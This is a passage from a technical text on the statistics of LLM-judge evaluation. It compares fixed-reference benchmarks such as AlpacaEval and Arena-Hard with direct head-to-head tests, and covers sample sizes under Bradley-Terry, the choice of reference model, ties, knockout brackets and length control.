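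$$\frac{p_A(1-p_B)}{p_B(1-p_A)}=\frac{p_A/(1-p_A)}{p_B/(1-p_B)}$$

Under Bradley-Terry, the right-hand side equals the odds that A beats B, so each discordant prompt gives exactly as much information as one direct judgement. If A beats B 55% of the time, 55% of discordant prompts will favour A, and the researcher again needs 617 of them.

Prompts on which both models beat R, or both lose to it, carry no information about their order. When both win at a rate near p, only about 2p(1 − p) of prompts are discordant, and every prompt costs two judgements. The total is 617/(p(1 − p)), so the reference design costs 1/(p(1 − p)) times as much as the direct test:

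| Both models' win rate against R | Discordant prompts | Prompts needed | Judgements needed | Cost relative to a direct test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1,234 | 2,468 | 4.0 |
| 70% | 42% | 1,469 | 2,938 | 4.8 |
| 90% | 18% | 3,428 | 6,856 | 11.1 |
| 95% | 9.5% | 6,495 | 12,990 | 21.1 |

Scoring against a fixed reference takes as many judgements at a 10% win rate as at 90%, because a reference that nearly always wins is as uninformative as one that nearly always loses.

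The formula can also convert an existing benchmark result into a number of direct judgements. Scoring two models on AlpacaEval takes 1,610 judgements. If both models score near 50%, these are equivalent to about 402 direct judgements, enough to detect a difference if A beats B at least 56.2% of the time. If both score near 90%, they are equivalent to only 145, and A would have to beat B about 60% of the time for the difference to be detectable.

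A judge that grades its preferences can recover a little of the loss. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used verdicts on a five-point scale, from clearly worse to clearly better, and simulated a test that also uses the size of each difference. At the average rate of uninformative prompts in their data, this test needed 930 prompts to detect a 5-point advantage, compared with 1,143 for a test that only counts wins.

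### When both models face the same stored response

The weakest assumption in that calculation is that the two models' results are independent. AlpacaEval compares both models with the same stored response, so if that response is poor, both are likely to beat it.

Son, Oh and colleagues (2024) point out in *Arena-Lite* that when a judge makes no errors, comparing A and B with a reference response separates them only if the reference's quality lies between theirs. A direct comparison by the same judge would separate them every time.

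It might seem that this must make the reference design more expensive, but it can make it cheaper. Give each response a quality equal to its model's strength plus random noise, drawn independently from a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve). The judge is now perfect, yet the win rates between models still obey Bradley-Terry exactly, because the difference between two Gumbel draws follows the logistic curve. If all three models are about equally strong, R's response is the middle one on a third of prompts, down from the half that independence implied. But R falls inside a wide gap more often than a narrow one, and the stronger model is ahead in more of the wide gaps. When A beats B 55% of the time overall, it wins about 57.5% of the discordant prompts, so 274 of them are enough. That means 823 prompts and about 1,650 judgements, or 2.7 times the cost of a direct test. In general the ratio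 in this model is

$$\frac{1}{p(1-p)(1+p)}$$

which is 5.8 when both models beat R 90% of the time and 10.1 when both beat it 10% of the time.

Similarity between A and B pushes the cost back up. Two models trained from one checkpoint on the same preference pairs will tend to do well on the same prompts, and R's response will then seldom fall between theirs. The following figures assume normally distributed quality, a perfect judge and an equally strong R whose quality is independent of both models':

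| Correlation between the quality of A's and B's responses | Prompts on which R separates them | Cost relative to a direct test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 23% | 3.7 |
| 0.8 | 14% | 5.7 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 8.1 |

Real judges make errors, mostly on close pairs, so a real comparison of two models probably falls somewhere between these idealised cases. In all of them, the reference design needs at least as many judgements as the head-to-head design.

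### Indirect comparison in medicine

Medical researchers met the same problem decades ago. Drug companies often test a new drug against a placebo, which leaves no trial comparing two drugs directly. *The results of direct and indirect treatment comparisons in meta-analysis* (Bucher, Guyatt and colleagues, 1997) proposed estimating each drug's effect against the control group in its own trials, then taking the difference. This keeps the benefit of randomisation within each trial, which is lost if all the patients who took each drug are pooled.

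Glenny, Altman and colleagues (2005), in *Indirect comparisons of competing interventions*, worked out the cost. Let one trial estimate an effect with variance σ². With k trials of drug A against placebo and k of drug B, the variance of the difference is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}+\frac{\sigma^2}{k}=\frac{2\sigma^2}{k}$$

If all 2k trials had compared A with B directly, the variance would have been σ²/(2k), a quarter of the indirect comparison's. An indirect comparison therefore needs four times as many trials for the same precision.

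This is the first row of the table for language models. The medical calculation assumes equal variance in every comparison. The log-odds estimated from n verdicts have a variance of 1/(n p(1 − p)), where p is the win rate, so the variance is similar across all three comparisons only when their win rates are about equally far from 50%. The medical figure therefore doesn't account for a placebo that loses 90% of the time.

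The fourfold figure also assumes equal numbers of trials on both sides. Thorlund and Mills (2012), in *Sample size and power considerations in network meta-analysis*, show that an indirect comparison based on n_A and n_B patients is as precise as a direct one with n_A n_B/(n_A + n_B) patients. With 1,000 patients in the trials of one drug and 10,000 in the trials of the other, the equivalent direct comparison has 909 patients. The same formula applies to win rates near 50%, so 1,000 judgements of a new model can never give more precision than 1,000 direct ones, however thoroughly other researchers have scored the DPO baseline. If differences between trials account for half the variation among the trials on each side, Thorlund and Mills estimate that an indirect comparison needs eight times as many patients as a direct one, instead of four.

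None of these figures accounts for bias. Bucher and colleagues' own example compared two treatments to prevent a form of pneumonia in people with HIV. The indirect comparison gave an odds ratio of 0.37 in favour of one treatment, while direct trials gave a risk ratio of 0.64. Odds ratios and risk ratios are on different scales, and the gap could be due to chance (p = 0.11), but the direct evidence suggested a much smaller benefit. Glenny and colleagues found considerable discrepancies in other cases, in no predictable direction, and recommended using direct evidence wherever it exists.

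In medicine, getting a direct comparison may require a new trial, but someone who has just scored a DPO model and a SimPO model on AlpacaEval already has both sets of responses and only needs to show them to the judge side by side. If scores are near 50% and the Bradley-Terry model holds, combining 805 direct judgements with the 1,610 against the reference would give about as much information as 1,207 direct judgements. Glenny and colleagues advise analysing the two kinds of evidence separately before deciding whether to pool them.

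### Ties and near-identical responses

The best argument against direct tests is that many judgements may be indecisive when the models are very alike. Two models trained from one checkpoint may answer many prompts almost identically, and the judge then calls a tie or changes its verdict when the order is swapped. If a share t of judgements are ties, the direct test needs 617/(1 − t) prompts. Lee reports that ties are most common between models with small margins, and these comparisons also need the most decisive judgements. If 35% of verdicts change with the order, as GPT-4's did on the similar answers used by Zheng and colleagues, the direct test would take about 950 prompts.

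If scoring against the reference produces no ties and scores near 50%, the direct test loses its fourfold advantage only when ties reach 75% of its judgements. A reference doesn't help with tied prompts either. If A and B write identical text, any difference between their verdicts against R is judging noise. The researcher can also find identical responses by comparing the strings, and record them as ties without having them judged.

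Ties matter more for interpreting the result. Suppose 90% of judgements are ties and A wins 60% of the rest. A large enough test will show that A is better, but A's win rate with ties counted as half is only 51%, and most users would not notice the difference.

### Shared random numbers

Some of the disagreement between two similar models comes from random sampling, since even identical copies of a model will answer the same prompt differently if each samples its own tokens. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, remove this source of noise by giving both models the same random numbers. At each step, the sampler adds a separate random number to each token's log-probability and picks the token with the highest total, so models that assign similar probabilities usually pick the same token. This changes how the two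 models' responses are paired but not either model's distribution of responses.

The effect is clearest on a prompt with one good answer and one bad one. Say A gives the good answer 60% of the time and B gives it 50% of the time:

| Sampling | A wins | Tie | B wins | A's win rate, ties count one half | A's win rate, ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 30% | 50% | 20% | 55% | 60% |
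| Shared random numbers | 10% | 90% | 0% | 55% | 100% |

Sharing the random numbers nearly doubles the rate of ties, but the test needs far fewer prompts. With independent sampling, 60% of decisive judgements favour A, so the researcher needs 153 of them, which takes about 306 prompts. With shared random numbers, every decisive judgement favours A, so five are enough to pass a 5% test, which takes about 66 prompts.

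Corvelo Benz and colleagues warn that independent sampling and sampling with shared random numbers can rank three models differently, even with unlimited data. In their example, which has two prompts with two possible answers each, independent sampling ranks the third model highest and the first lowest, while shared random numbers rank the first highest. But their win rate counts only outright wins. If a tie counts as half a win, both methods give the order that shared random numbers produced. With more than two levels of quality, the choice of sampling can change the win rate even when ties count. In the earlier example, where A's responses have qualities 2, 4 and 9 and B's have 1, 6 and 8, A wins 5/9 of the time under independent sampling. If sharing made both models write their worst, middle and best responses together, A would win 2/3 of the time.

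In their experiment, GPT-4o compared six Llama models on 500 questions from Chatbot Arena users, with ten random seeds per question. One model had eight billion parameters, and three were compressed versions of it. With independent sampling, the original and its 8-bit version had average win rates of 38.6% and 38.3% and could not be told apart. With shared random numbers, the rates were 36.7% and 35.6%, a clear difference, and ties between the two models rose by 24%.

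Sharing random numbers doesn't have this side effect in a fixed-reference test. Each model's response is scored separately against a stored response, so the expected difference between two average scores doesn't depend on how the responses are paired. Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove that the variance of the difference falls by twice the covariance between the two models' scores. On multiple-choice questions, this reduced the number of samples needed by 40% in a comparison of the one- and three-billion-parameter models, and by up to 75% for more similar models. The method requires a shared vocabulary, which two models trained from the same checkpoint have, but the researchers didn't test it on models trained with different preference objectives. It will help less the more that training has made the models differ.

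### More than two objectives

With k objectives, scoring against a reference takes k sets of judgements and comparing every pair takes k(k − 1)/2. These numbers are equal at k = 3, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise against using a reference when comparing three or fewer models.

That count assumes that the same number of judgements is equally informative in both designs. To compare any two models as precisely as 617 direct judgements would, each model needs 1,234 judgements against the reference if scores are near 50%, and more otherwise. Comparing every pair then takes as many judgements in total as using the reference when there are five models, or about twelve if the models score near 90%.

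Even this understates the case for direct comparison, because it analyses every pair alone. The reference design relies on Bradley-Terry to connect the scores. If a researcher makes the same assumption for the full set of pairings, the results of A against C and B against C also help to compare A with B. With k equally strong models, each pair then needs only 2/k as many judgements of its own:

| Models | Scores against a reference | Every pair, analysed alone | Every pair, one Bradley-Terry fit |
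|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,468 | 617 | 617 |
| 3 | 3,702 | 1,851 | 1,234 |
| 5 | 6,170 | 6,170 | 2,468 |
| 10 | 12,340 | 27,765 | 5,553 |

The design in the last column never needs more than half as many judgements as the one in the first, but most of its evidence about any pair of models is indirect. With ten models, only a fifth of that evidence comes from comparing the two directly.

Most papers don't need to compare every pair. Someone who proposes a new objective wants to know whether it beats each of the k − 1 existing ones, which takes k − 1 direct matches. For the ten models in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, that would have been nine matches, one fewer than the ten reference scores. Stored scores save more judgements when many groups share them, since a model added to an established leaderboard needs only one set of judgements to be compared with every model already there.

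### Knockout tournaments

Arena-Lite, the method of Son and colleagues, compares models directly and needs fewer judgements than comparing each one with a reference. For each prompt, it shuffles the models into a new random knockout bracket. The judge compares the responses in each pair, and the winners advance until one is left. A Bradley-Terry fit to all the matches gives the final ranking. A knockout among k models takes k − 1 matches per prompt, one fewer than comparing each model with a reference. Every model appears in at least one match per prompt, and the strongest appear in the most.

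Son and colleagues tested this on 19 models and Arena-Hard's 500 prompts, and measured how well each ranking matched Chatbot Arena's. The figures are median Spearman correlations over 500 trials:

| Judge | Fixed reference | Arena-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.964 | 0.970 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.912 | 0.933 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.924 | 0.930 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.820 | 0.850 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.756 | 0.811 |
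| Gemma-2-2B | 0.592 | 0.552 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.089 | −0.124 |

The knockout did better than the fixed reference with every judge of seven billion parameters or more, but worse with the two smallest, despite the abstract's claim of higher reliability "even with smaller datasets or weaker judges". The fixed reference was also slightly ahead, 0.963 to 0.960, with GPT-4o as the judge and 250 prompts. With GPT-4o and 500 prompts, the knockout's gain was about the size that three swaps of neighbouring models in the ranking would produce.

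A knockout between 19 models takes 18 matches per prompt, so 500 prompts produce 9,000 judgements. There are 171 possible pairs of models, so each pair meets only about 53 times on average. That is enough to rank a model roughly among the 19, but far fewer than the 617 judgements needed to establish which of two models is better when one wins 55% of the time.

The bracket can also distort the Bradley-Terry fit, because it selects responses as well as models. Suppose there are two strong models and two weak ones, and a strong model has 4-to-1 odds against a weak one. If a weak model beats a strong one in the first round and meets the other strong one in the final, its chance of winning the final is 20% under Bradley-Terry. With a perfect judge and the Gumbel qualities used above, its chance is 50%, because it reached the final by writing a better response than a strong model did to the same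 prompt. Later rounds therefore make weak models look stronger than they are, which shrinks the estimated gaps between models and could distort the size of a lead more than the order. Son and colleagues' simulation in support of the design could not have shown this, because it drew every match independently of the earlier rounds.

For adding one new model to a finished ranking, the same study found that scoring the model against the top model's responses was more reliable than placing it with a procedure similar to binary search. SWIM also resembles binary search.

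### Choosing the most informative pairs

A platform can choose each match for the information it is expected to provide, rather than leave the pairings to a bracket. Under Bradley-Terry, a match that the stronger side wins with probability p provides p(1 − p) units of Fisher information, a standard measure of precision, about the difference in strength. An even match provides 0.25 and a 90–10 match 0.09, so almost three 90–10 matches are needed to equal one even match. Multiplying that ratio by the basic fourfold increase in judgements from going through a reference gives the elevenfold increase in the 90% row above. *Inclusion Arena* (2025) uses this argument to justify pairing models with similar ratings.

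*Fewer Battles, More Gain* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that picks pairs by their effect on the whole set of estimated strengths. One version minimises the total variance of the estimates (A-optimality). The other maximises the determinant of the information matrix (D-optimality), which shrinks the joint region of uncertainty around all the strengths. The paper reports more precise rankings than existing methods from the same number of matches, on both simulated and real data.

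Choosing pairs based on earlier results complicates the analysis. If Bradley-Terry holds only approximately, the fitted strengths depend on which pairs were compared most often. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) therefore defines its target as an average that gives every pair equal weight, and corrects the estimate for how the platform chose pairs.

Both of Liu and colleagues' criteria aim to rank all the models well. A researcher testing one objective against another cares only about the difference in strength between two models, s_A − s_B. When A and B are similar in strength, a match between them provides at least as much information about that difference as any other match.

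## How the choice of reference changes the result

In a fixed-reference test, the strength of the reference determines how well the scores separate two models, and its length and style can affect which model scores higher. Scores from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same reference, but a reference that suits one generation of models may be too weak for the next.

### Scores near 100%

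Suppose model A beats a weak starting model on 98% of prompts and model B beats it on 97%. A's odds of winning are then 49 to 1, and B's are about 32 to 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A should therefore win about 60% of direct comparisons with B. If the scores were 51% and 50%, the same one-point gap would imply a win rate of only 51%.

Scores this close to 0% or 100% are saturated. On AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, A would lose to the starting model about 16 times and B about 24 times, so the ranking depends on a difference of eight prompts. If the two models' results are independent, the standard error of the gap is 0.8 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Comparing A and B directly on the same prompts would almost always detect a true win rate of 60%.

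Judging errors narrow the gap further. Suppose A really beats the starting model 99.5% of the time and B beats it 98% of the time, which implies that A beats B 80% of the time. If the judge picks the wrong response on a random 2% of prompts, the scores become 97.5% and 96.1%, and A's implied win rate against B falls to about 62%.

The Bradley-Terry conversion can also fail badly at this end of the scale. In the summarisation experiment by Munos and colleagues, the scores against the starting model imply that RLHF would win about 64% of direct comparisons with the best Nash-MD model, but it won 40%.

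### Scores near zero

A reference that is too strong causes the same problem. In their SimPO experiments, Meng and colleagues used GPT-4-0314 as the opponent on Arena-Hard and GPT-4-Preview-1106, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, on AlpacaEval 2. The table covers two of their four settings. For Mistral-Base, they fine-tuned the starting model themselves on public data, while for Llama-3-Instruct they started from Meta's instruction-tuned release. The AlpacaEval 2 columns give the raw win rate, then the length-controlled one.

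| Objective | Mistral-Base, AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral-Base, Arena-Hard | Llama-3-Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama-3-Instruct, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 6.2% / 8.4% | 1.3% | 25.3% / 26.0% | 22.3% |
| KTO | 9.1% / 13.1% | 5.6% | 31.8% / 33.1% | 26.4% |
| IPO | 9.4% / 11.8% | 7.5% | 35.6% / 35.6% | 30.5% |
| DPO | 12.5% / 15.1% | 10.4% | 37.9% / 40.3% | 32.6% |
| SimPO | 20.8% / 21.5% | 16.6% | 40.5% / 44.7% | 33.8% |

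KTO raised the Arena-Hard scores of both starting models by about four points, from 1.3% to 5.6% for Mistral-Base and from 22.3% to 26.4% for the other model. Mistral-Base's starting score is equivalent to only six or seven wins in 500. Under Bradley-Terry, its gain implies that the KTO model beats its starting model 82% of the time, while the other model's gain implies only 56%. Comparing the gains in points would suggest that KTO helped both models equally.

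Confidence intervals near zero can mislead in the same way. The 95% interval for the 1.3% score is narrow, from 0.9% to 1.8%, yet a model that truly scored 1.8% would beat one that truly scored 0.9% about 67% of the time. The interval for SimPO's 33.8% is four times as wide in percentage points, but a model at its upper end would beat one at its lower end only 54% of the time.

Small differences between these scores also need caution because the paper reports two different scores for one method. R-DPO, a variant of DPO that penalises length, scores 8.0% on Arena-Hard in the main results for Mistral-Base and 9.9% in the appendix.

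Two years later, small models still score close to zero on the newer version of Arena-Hard. Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeArena*, present software that runs several benchmarks with a judge of the user's choice. They tested eight open models, with Gemma 4 31B as the judge. On Arena-Hard v0.1, the opponent was GPT-4-0314. On v2.0, it was o3-mini for 500 technical prompts and Gemini 2.0 Flash for 250 creative-writing prompts. These are the results for seven of the models, with 95% intervals in brackets:

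| Model | Arena-Hard v0.1 | Arena-Hard v2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 81% (78–84) | 50% (46–53) |
| Olmo-3-7B | 51% (46–55) | 13% (10–15) |
| SmolLM3-3B | 24% (20–28) | 4% (3–6) |
| Tiny-Aya-Global | 20% (17–23) | 2% (1–3) |
| Apertus-8B | 13% (10–15) | 2% (1–3) |
| EuroLLM-9B | 7% (5–9) | 1% (0–2) |
| EuroLLM-1.7B | 1% (0–1) | 0% (0–0) |

On Arena-Hard v0.1, Tiny-Aya-Global is clearly ahead of Apertus-8B, and the scores imply that it would win about 63% of direct comparisons. On v2.0, the two models have the same score and interval. The prompts changed along with the opponents, so a stronger opponent may not be the only cause. A researcher who used v2.0 to compare objectives on an Apertus-sized model would learn almost nothing. It would work well for Qwen3.5-9B, because the newer opponents are well matched to that model.

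More varied opponents help distinguish weak models. Lushtaku and colleagues also computed an Elo rating for each model from 1,000 judged matches against models from Chatbot Arena's data. EuroLLM-9B is rated 142 points above EuroLLM-1.7B, which corresponds to a win rate of 69%, but the two models are one percentage point apart on Arena-Hard v2.0.

### Twenty-two references on one benchmark

To measure how much the choice of reference matters, Don-Yehiya and colleagues used each of 22 released models in turn as the reference, which they call the "anchor". Five open models served as judges: DeepSeek-V3, GPT-OSS 120B and 20B, and Qwen3 235B and 8B. Each judge compared all 231 pairs of models on each of the 750 prompts in Arena-Hard v2.0, for a total of 866,250 comparisons across the five judges.

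For each judge and each reference, they ranked the models by their scores against that reference. They then measured each ranking's Kendall correlation with their gold standard, a Bradley-Terry ranking fitted to all of the same judge's pairings, and with Chatbot Arena's human ranking from September 2025.

When they plotted a reference's own rank against the correlation its scores achieved, the points formed an inverted U. Models in the middle of the ranking made the best references, and the strongest and weakest made the worst. The table shows a selection, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge:

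| Reference | Correlation with all-pairs ranking | Pairs in a different order, out of 231 | Correlation with human ranking | Informative share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.957 | 5 | 0.514 | 57.8% |
| o3 Mini | 0.948 | 6 | 0.486 | 61.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.905 | 11 | 0.581 | 59.0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.844 | 18 | 0.571 | 57.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.827 | 20 | 0.448 | 50.9% |
| o3 | 0.818 | 21 | 0.324 | 45.5% |

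The informative share in the last column is how often two models get different verdicts against the reference on the same prompt. The judges used a five-point scale, so a slight loss and a clear loss count as different verdicts. The share can therefore exceed 50%, which is roughly the maximum for win-or-loss verdicts.

The strongest model, o3, beat all 21 others on about 500 of the 750 prompts. With o3 as the reference and only win-or-loss verdicts, those prompts would not have helped rank the other models. The five-point scale recovers some of that information, but only 45.5% of comparisons with o3 are informative. Even with o3 Mini, the most informative reference, 39% of comparisons do not distinguish between the models.

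To allow for this, Don-Yehiya and colleagues divide the number of informative prompts a test needs by the informative share. The first column below gives the stronger model's share of the informative prompts:

| Informative prompts favouring the stronger model | Informative prompts needed | Total prompts, o3 Mini as reference | Total prompts, o3 as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
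| 60% | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 65% | 67 | 110 | 149 |
| 70% | 37 | 61 | 83 |
| 75% | 23 | 38 | 52 |

Arena-Hard v2.0 has too few prompts to detect the smallest of these advantages with either reference. The table also shows that a good reference improves detection only modestly over a bad one. By this measure, 750 prompts with o3 are as informative as about 560 with o3 Mini.

Lost information can't fully explain why o3 is such a poor reference. With around 600 prompts, the average reference matches the human ranking about as well as the all-pairs ranking does. With o3 as the reference, the correlation with the human ranking is still far lower even at 750 prompts. This may be because the prompts on which o3 sometimes loses are unusual, so scores against it mostly measure how models perform where o3 is weak.

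The informative share is more useful for identifying bad references than for choosing among decent ones. Across all 22 references, it explains 59% of the variation in the correlation with the all-pairs ranking. Among the 17 with a share above 56%, it explains only about 6%.

### How far these results carry

The evidence is firmest for the strong end of the inverted U. o3 was the worst reference by both measures with all five judges. At the weak end, Llama 4 Maverick was among the worst references with three judges but above average with both GPT-OSS judges.

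Don-Yehiya and colleagues repeated the experiment on AlpacaEval's prompts with 11 models. Falcon 40B, an old and weak model, was the worst reference. The second worst was GPT-4 Turbo (Preview), apparently AlpacaEval 2's default. Using it as the reference put six of the 55 pairs in a different order from the all-pairs ranking. With either of the best references, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2 72B, only one pair was in a different order.

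The gold all-pairs ranking comes from the same judge as the scores it is used to check, so a reference can match it well while sharing all the judge's biases. Each reference's own 21 pairings are also part of the data behind that ranking. Human preferences provide a more independent check, and the results are less clear-cut. Qwen3 235B has one of the lowest correlations with DeepSeek-V3's all-pairs ranking but the second-highest with the human ranking. Six of the 22 references matched the human ranking better than the all-pairs ranking did, which had a correlation of 0.495, though chance always contributes to the results of the best few out of 22.

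The paper also claims that the choice of reference matters about as much as the choice of judge, and often more. The best judge's all-pairs ranking correlates with the human ranking at 0.514 and the worst judge's at 0.333, a difference of 0.181 (misprinted in the text as 1.81). For a given judge, the gap between the best and worst references is 0.181 to 0.305 in the paper's summary table and 0.162 to 0.295 in its full results.

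These ranges support "about as much" better than "often more", because the range across 22 references will usually be wider than the range across five judges. The standard deviation of the correlation, which is a fairer comparison, is between 0.04 and 0.07 across references and about 0.07 across judges.

The study compared 22 released models, mostly from different developers and of widely different strengths. Nobody has run the same experiment on models trained from one checkpoint with different objectives. In that setting, a reference can be far stronger or weaker than every model being compared. This is a worse mismatch than any in the study, where each reference was one of the 22 models. Don-Yehiya and colleagues stress that "mediocre" is relative, and that the best reference is similar in ability to the models being compared.

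### Choosing a reference

Their advice begins with avoiding an outside reference where possible, and it fits research on training objectives well:

- If a paper proposes a new training method and there is a similar existing one, compare the two directly. The new model then serves as the reference, and the paper should draw no conclusions about other pairs.
- With up to three models, compare every pair.
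- With four or more, decide which comparisons matter and report those win rates, unless the paper needs a full ranking.
- For a full ranking, choose a reference of middling strength, check it in a small pilot and report its informative share.

The pilot can be very small. With eight or more models, judging ten prompts predicted the references' full informative shares with a correlation above 0.91 and reliably placed the strongest and weakest models among the three least informative references. Using several references also improves the ranking, but the gain was smaller on average than from replacing the strongest model with a randomly chosen reference.

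For models trained from one checkpoint, a finished model of the same size, such as the Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that Choi and colleagues used, is a reasonable reference. The starting model is a natural reference only while training gains are small, because a successful objective soon pushes scores against it towards 100%.

### Length and style

A reference of the right strength can still distort the comparison if its responses are unusually long or short. The regression in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* separates length from the rest of the judge's preference. For model A, reference R and prompt x,

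$$P(A \text{ beats } R)=\sigma\!\left(\theta_A-\theta_R+\phi_A\tanh\!\left(\frac{\ell_A-\ell_R}{\mathrm{sd}(\ell_A-\ell_R)}\right)+(\psi_A-\psi_R)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

The θ terms are the models' general strengths, as in Bradley-Terry. ℓ_A and ℓ_R are the lengths of the two responses, and φ_A measures how strongly length affects the verdicts on A. The tanh function levels off at 1 and −1, so once a response is much longer than the other, it gains little from extra length. The last term accounts for difficulty, where γ_x is the difficulty of the prompt and the ψ terms describe how each model's performance changes with difficulty.

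The length-controlled win rate sets the middle term to zero and averages over the prompts:

$$W_{\text{LC}}(A,R)=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\sigma\big(\theta_A-\theta_R+(\psi_A-\psi_R)\,\gamma_x\big)\right]$$

It estimates how often A would win if its responses were as long as the reference's.

Because tanh levels off, the reference's length can change the gap between two raw scores. Suppose A, B and R are equally good, A's responses are 2,000 characters long and B's are 1,500. Let φ be 1 for both models and the standard deviation 500. If R's responses are 1,750 characters long, A scores 61% and B scores 39%. If R's responses are 500 characters long, A scores 73% and B scores 72%, because both models' responses are much longer than R's and get nearly the full length bonus.

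A direct test doesn't remove the judge's length bias either. In the same example, A would beat B 68% of the time just because its responses are longer.

Real scores are very sensitive to response length. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* reports a test in which GPT-4 Turbo, the benchmark's reference model, was prompted to be as concise or as detailed as possible, and the results were scored against its standard responses. The concise version had a raw win rate of 22.9% and the detailed one 64.3%. After length control, the scores were 41.9% and 51.6%. The concise version may still score lower because it left out something useful, or because the correction is incomplete.

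Length also affects how preference-trained models compare with others. On the March 2024 leaderboard, a DPO-trained Mistral model using the best of 16 samples had a raw win rate of 34.9%, compared with 29.0% for Claude 3 Opus, but its responses were almost twice as long. After length control, the Mistral model's win rate fell to 30.0% and Claude 3 Opus's rose to 40.4%.

When Meng and colleagues trained models from Mistral-Instruct, length control reversed the order of two objectives, CPO and DPO. CPO, which adds a supervised term and trains without a reference model, had a raw win rate of 28.8%, compared with 24.9% for DPO. But CPO's responses were about 80% longer, and with length control it scored 23.8% and DPO 26.8%. In another experiment, where a stronger ranking model chose the preference pairs, DPO and SimPO tied at 47.5% without length control, but SimPO led by 53.7% to 48.2% with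 it.

### What length control leaves out

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* notes that a regression fitted against one reference can also predict the win rate between any two models on the leaderboard. For models A and B, the prediction relies on the length effects φ_A and φ_B, which come from comparisons with the reference R, and uses no direct comparison of A with B. If A and B give similar answers, length may influence the judge more when they are compared with each other than when either is compared with R, and the correction can't detect that.

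The correction also works poorly if A is nearly always much longer than R. The tanh term is then close to 1 on every prompt, and the regression can't separate a preference for A from a preference for length. A penalty in the fit keeps φ small, so most of the advantage is counted as A's strength and remains in the corrected score.

The penalty limits how much someone can inflate a model's corrected score by shortening its bad responses to a few characters, which makes the regression attribute their losses to length. Doing this to GPT-4's outputs produced a raw score of 3.7% and a corrected score of 25.9% without the penalty and 12.2% with it.

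Headings, lists, tone and a judge's preference for its own writing still affect the score unless the regression includes them. Arena-Hard v2.0 corrects for markdown formatting as well as length, according to Lushtaku and colleagues. Length control may also hide part of an objective's benefit if the objective teaches a model to give fuller answers that users prefer.

To compare A with B, it is better to fit the same kind of regression to verdicts from direct comparisons of the two and set the difference between their response lengths to zero, so that the correction applies to the comparison the researcher cares about. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, a package for fitting Bradley-Terry to comparisons between models, includes a related example of a leaderboard that corrects for style. Reporting the result with and without the correction shows how much of a model's advantage depends on length.

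### Keeping the same reference

The main argument for a constant reference is that it puts results from different papers and dates on one scale. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* scores 72 models against GPT-4-0314 on the same 500 prompts. Readers can use such scores to check whether a paper's DPO baseline is much weaker than other researchers' DPO models, which a direct test between the paper's own two models would not reveal.

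A fixed reference can separate a broad range of models well. LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) reports that Arena-Hard v0.1 separated 87.4% of the pairs among 20 leading models with 95% confidence, and length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 separated 83.2%. Most of those models came from different developers or generations, so these results are little evidence of how well a fixed reference separates two objectives whose scores differ by a point or two.

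However, a fixed reference becomes easier to beat as models improve. GPT-4-0314 was one of those 20 leading models in 2024, but in the 2026 results above, Qwen3.5-9B beat it 81% of the time. Replacing the reference with a stronger model separates strong models again, but the new scores aren't directly comparable with the old ones, and small models' scores may fall close to zero.

Scores can also stop being comparable when the reference stays the same. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, three judges scored the same models against GPT-4 Turbo:

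| Judge | Score of Claude 3 Opus | Score of Mistral Large | Score of GPT-4-0613 | Score of GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.4% | 32.7% | 30.2% | 19.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3% | 28.2% | 20.5% | 16.7% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 45.5% | 34.3% | 28.9% |

All three judges rank the four models in the same order, but Mistral Large's score varies by 17 points between judges. Comparing scores from different judges could therefore put Mistral Large (45.5%) ahead of Claude 3 Opus (40.4%), although every judge scores Claude 3 Opus higher. The gaps between these models are also much larger than those between most pairs of objectives, so the stable order doesn't show that a two-point lead would remain under a different judge.

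Changing the judge's instructions can have a similar effect. Lushtaku and colleagues ask the judge for two scores from 0 to 10 instead of a verdict, and warn that their results are not comparable with the benchmarks' published leaderboards. Even if the instructions stay the same, the company behind a closed judge may update it without notice or withdraw it. For example, OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o, the original judge for a multilingual version of Arena-Hard.

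A score from another paper is safe to reuse only if the prompts, the reference's stored responses, the exact judge, its instructions and the scoring rules all match. Lushtaku and colleagues advise against copying numbers from a table unless the software versions match too, and recommend running every method again. If the earlier researchers released their models or responses, rerunning mostly means paying for new judgements, and the same responses can also be used in a direct comparison.

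## From comparing trained models to comparing objectives

Both designs compare finished checkpoints. If a SimPO checkpoint beats a DPO checkpoint, the reason may be the loss, a lucky training run, better-chosen settings or a larger move away from the starting model. Comparing the objectives requires separating the effect of the loss from these other causes.

### Variation between training runs

A random seed determines, among other things, the order in which training goes through the preference pairs, so the same objective, data and settings produce a slightly different model with each seed. A single run's score is therefore the objective's average score over all seeds, plus a deviation due to that run's seed, plus judging noise. Testing on more prompts reduces the judging noise but not the deviation due to the seed.

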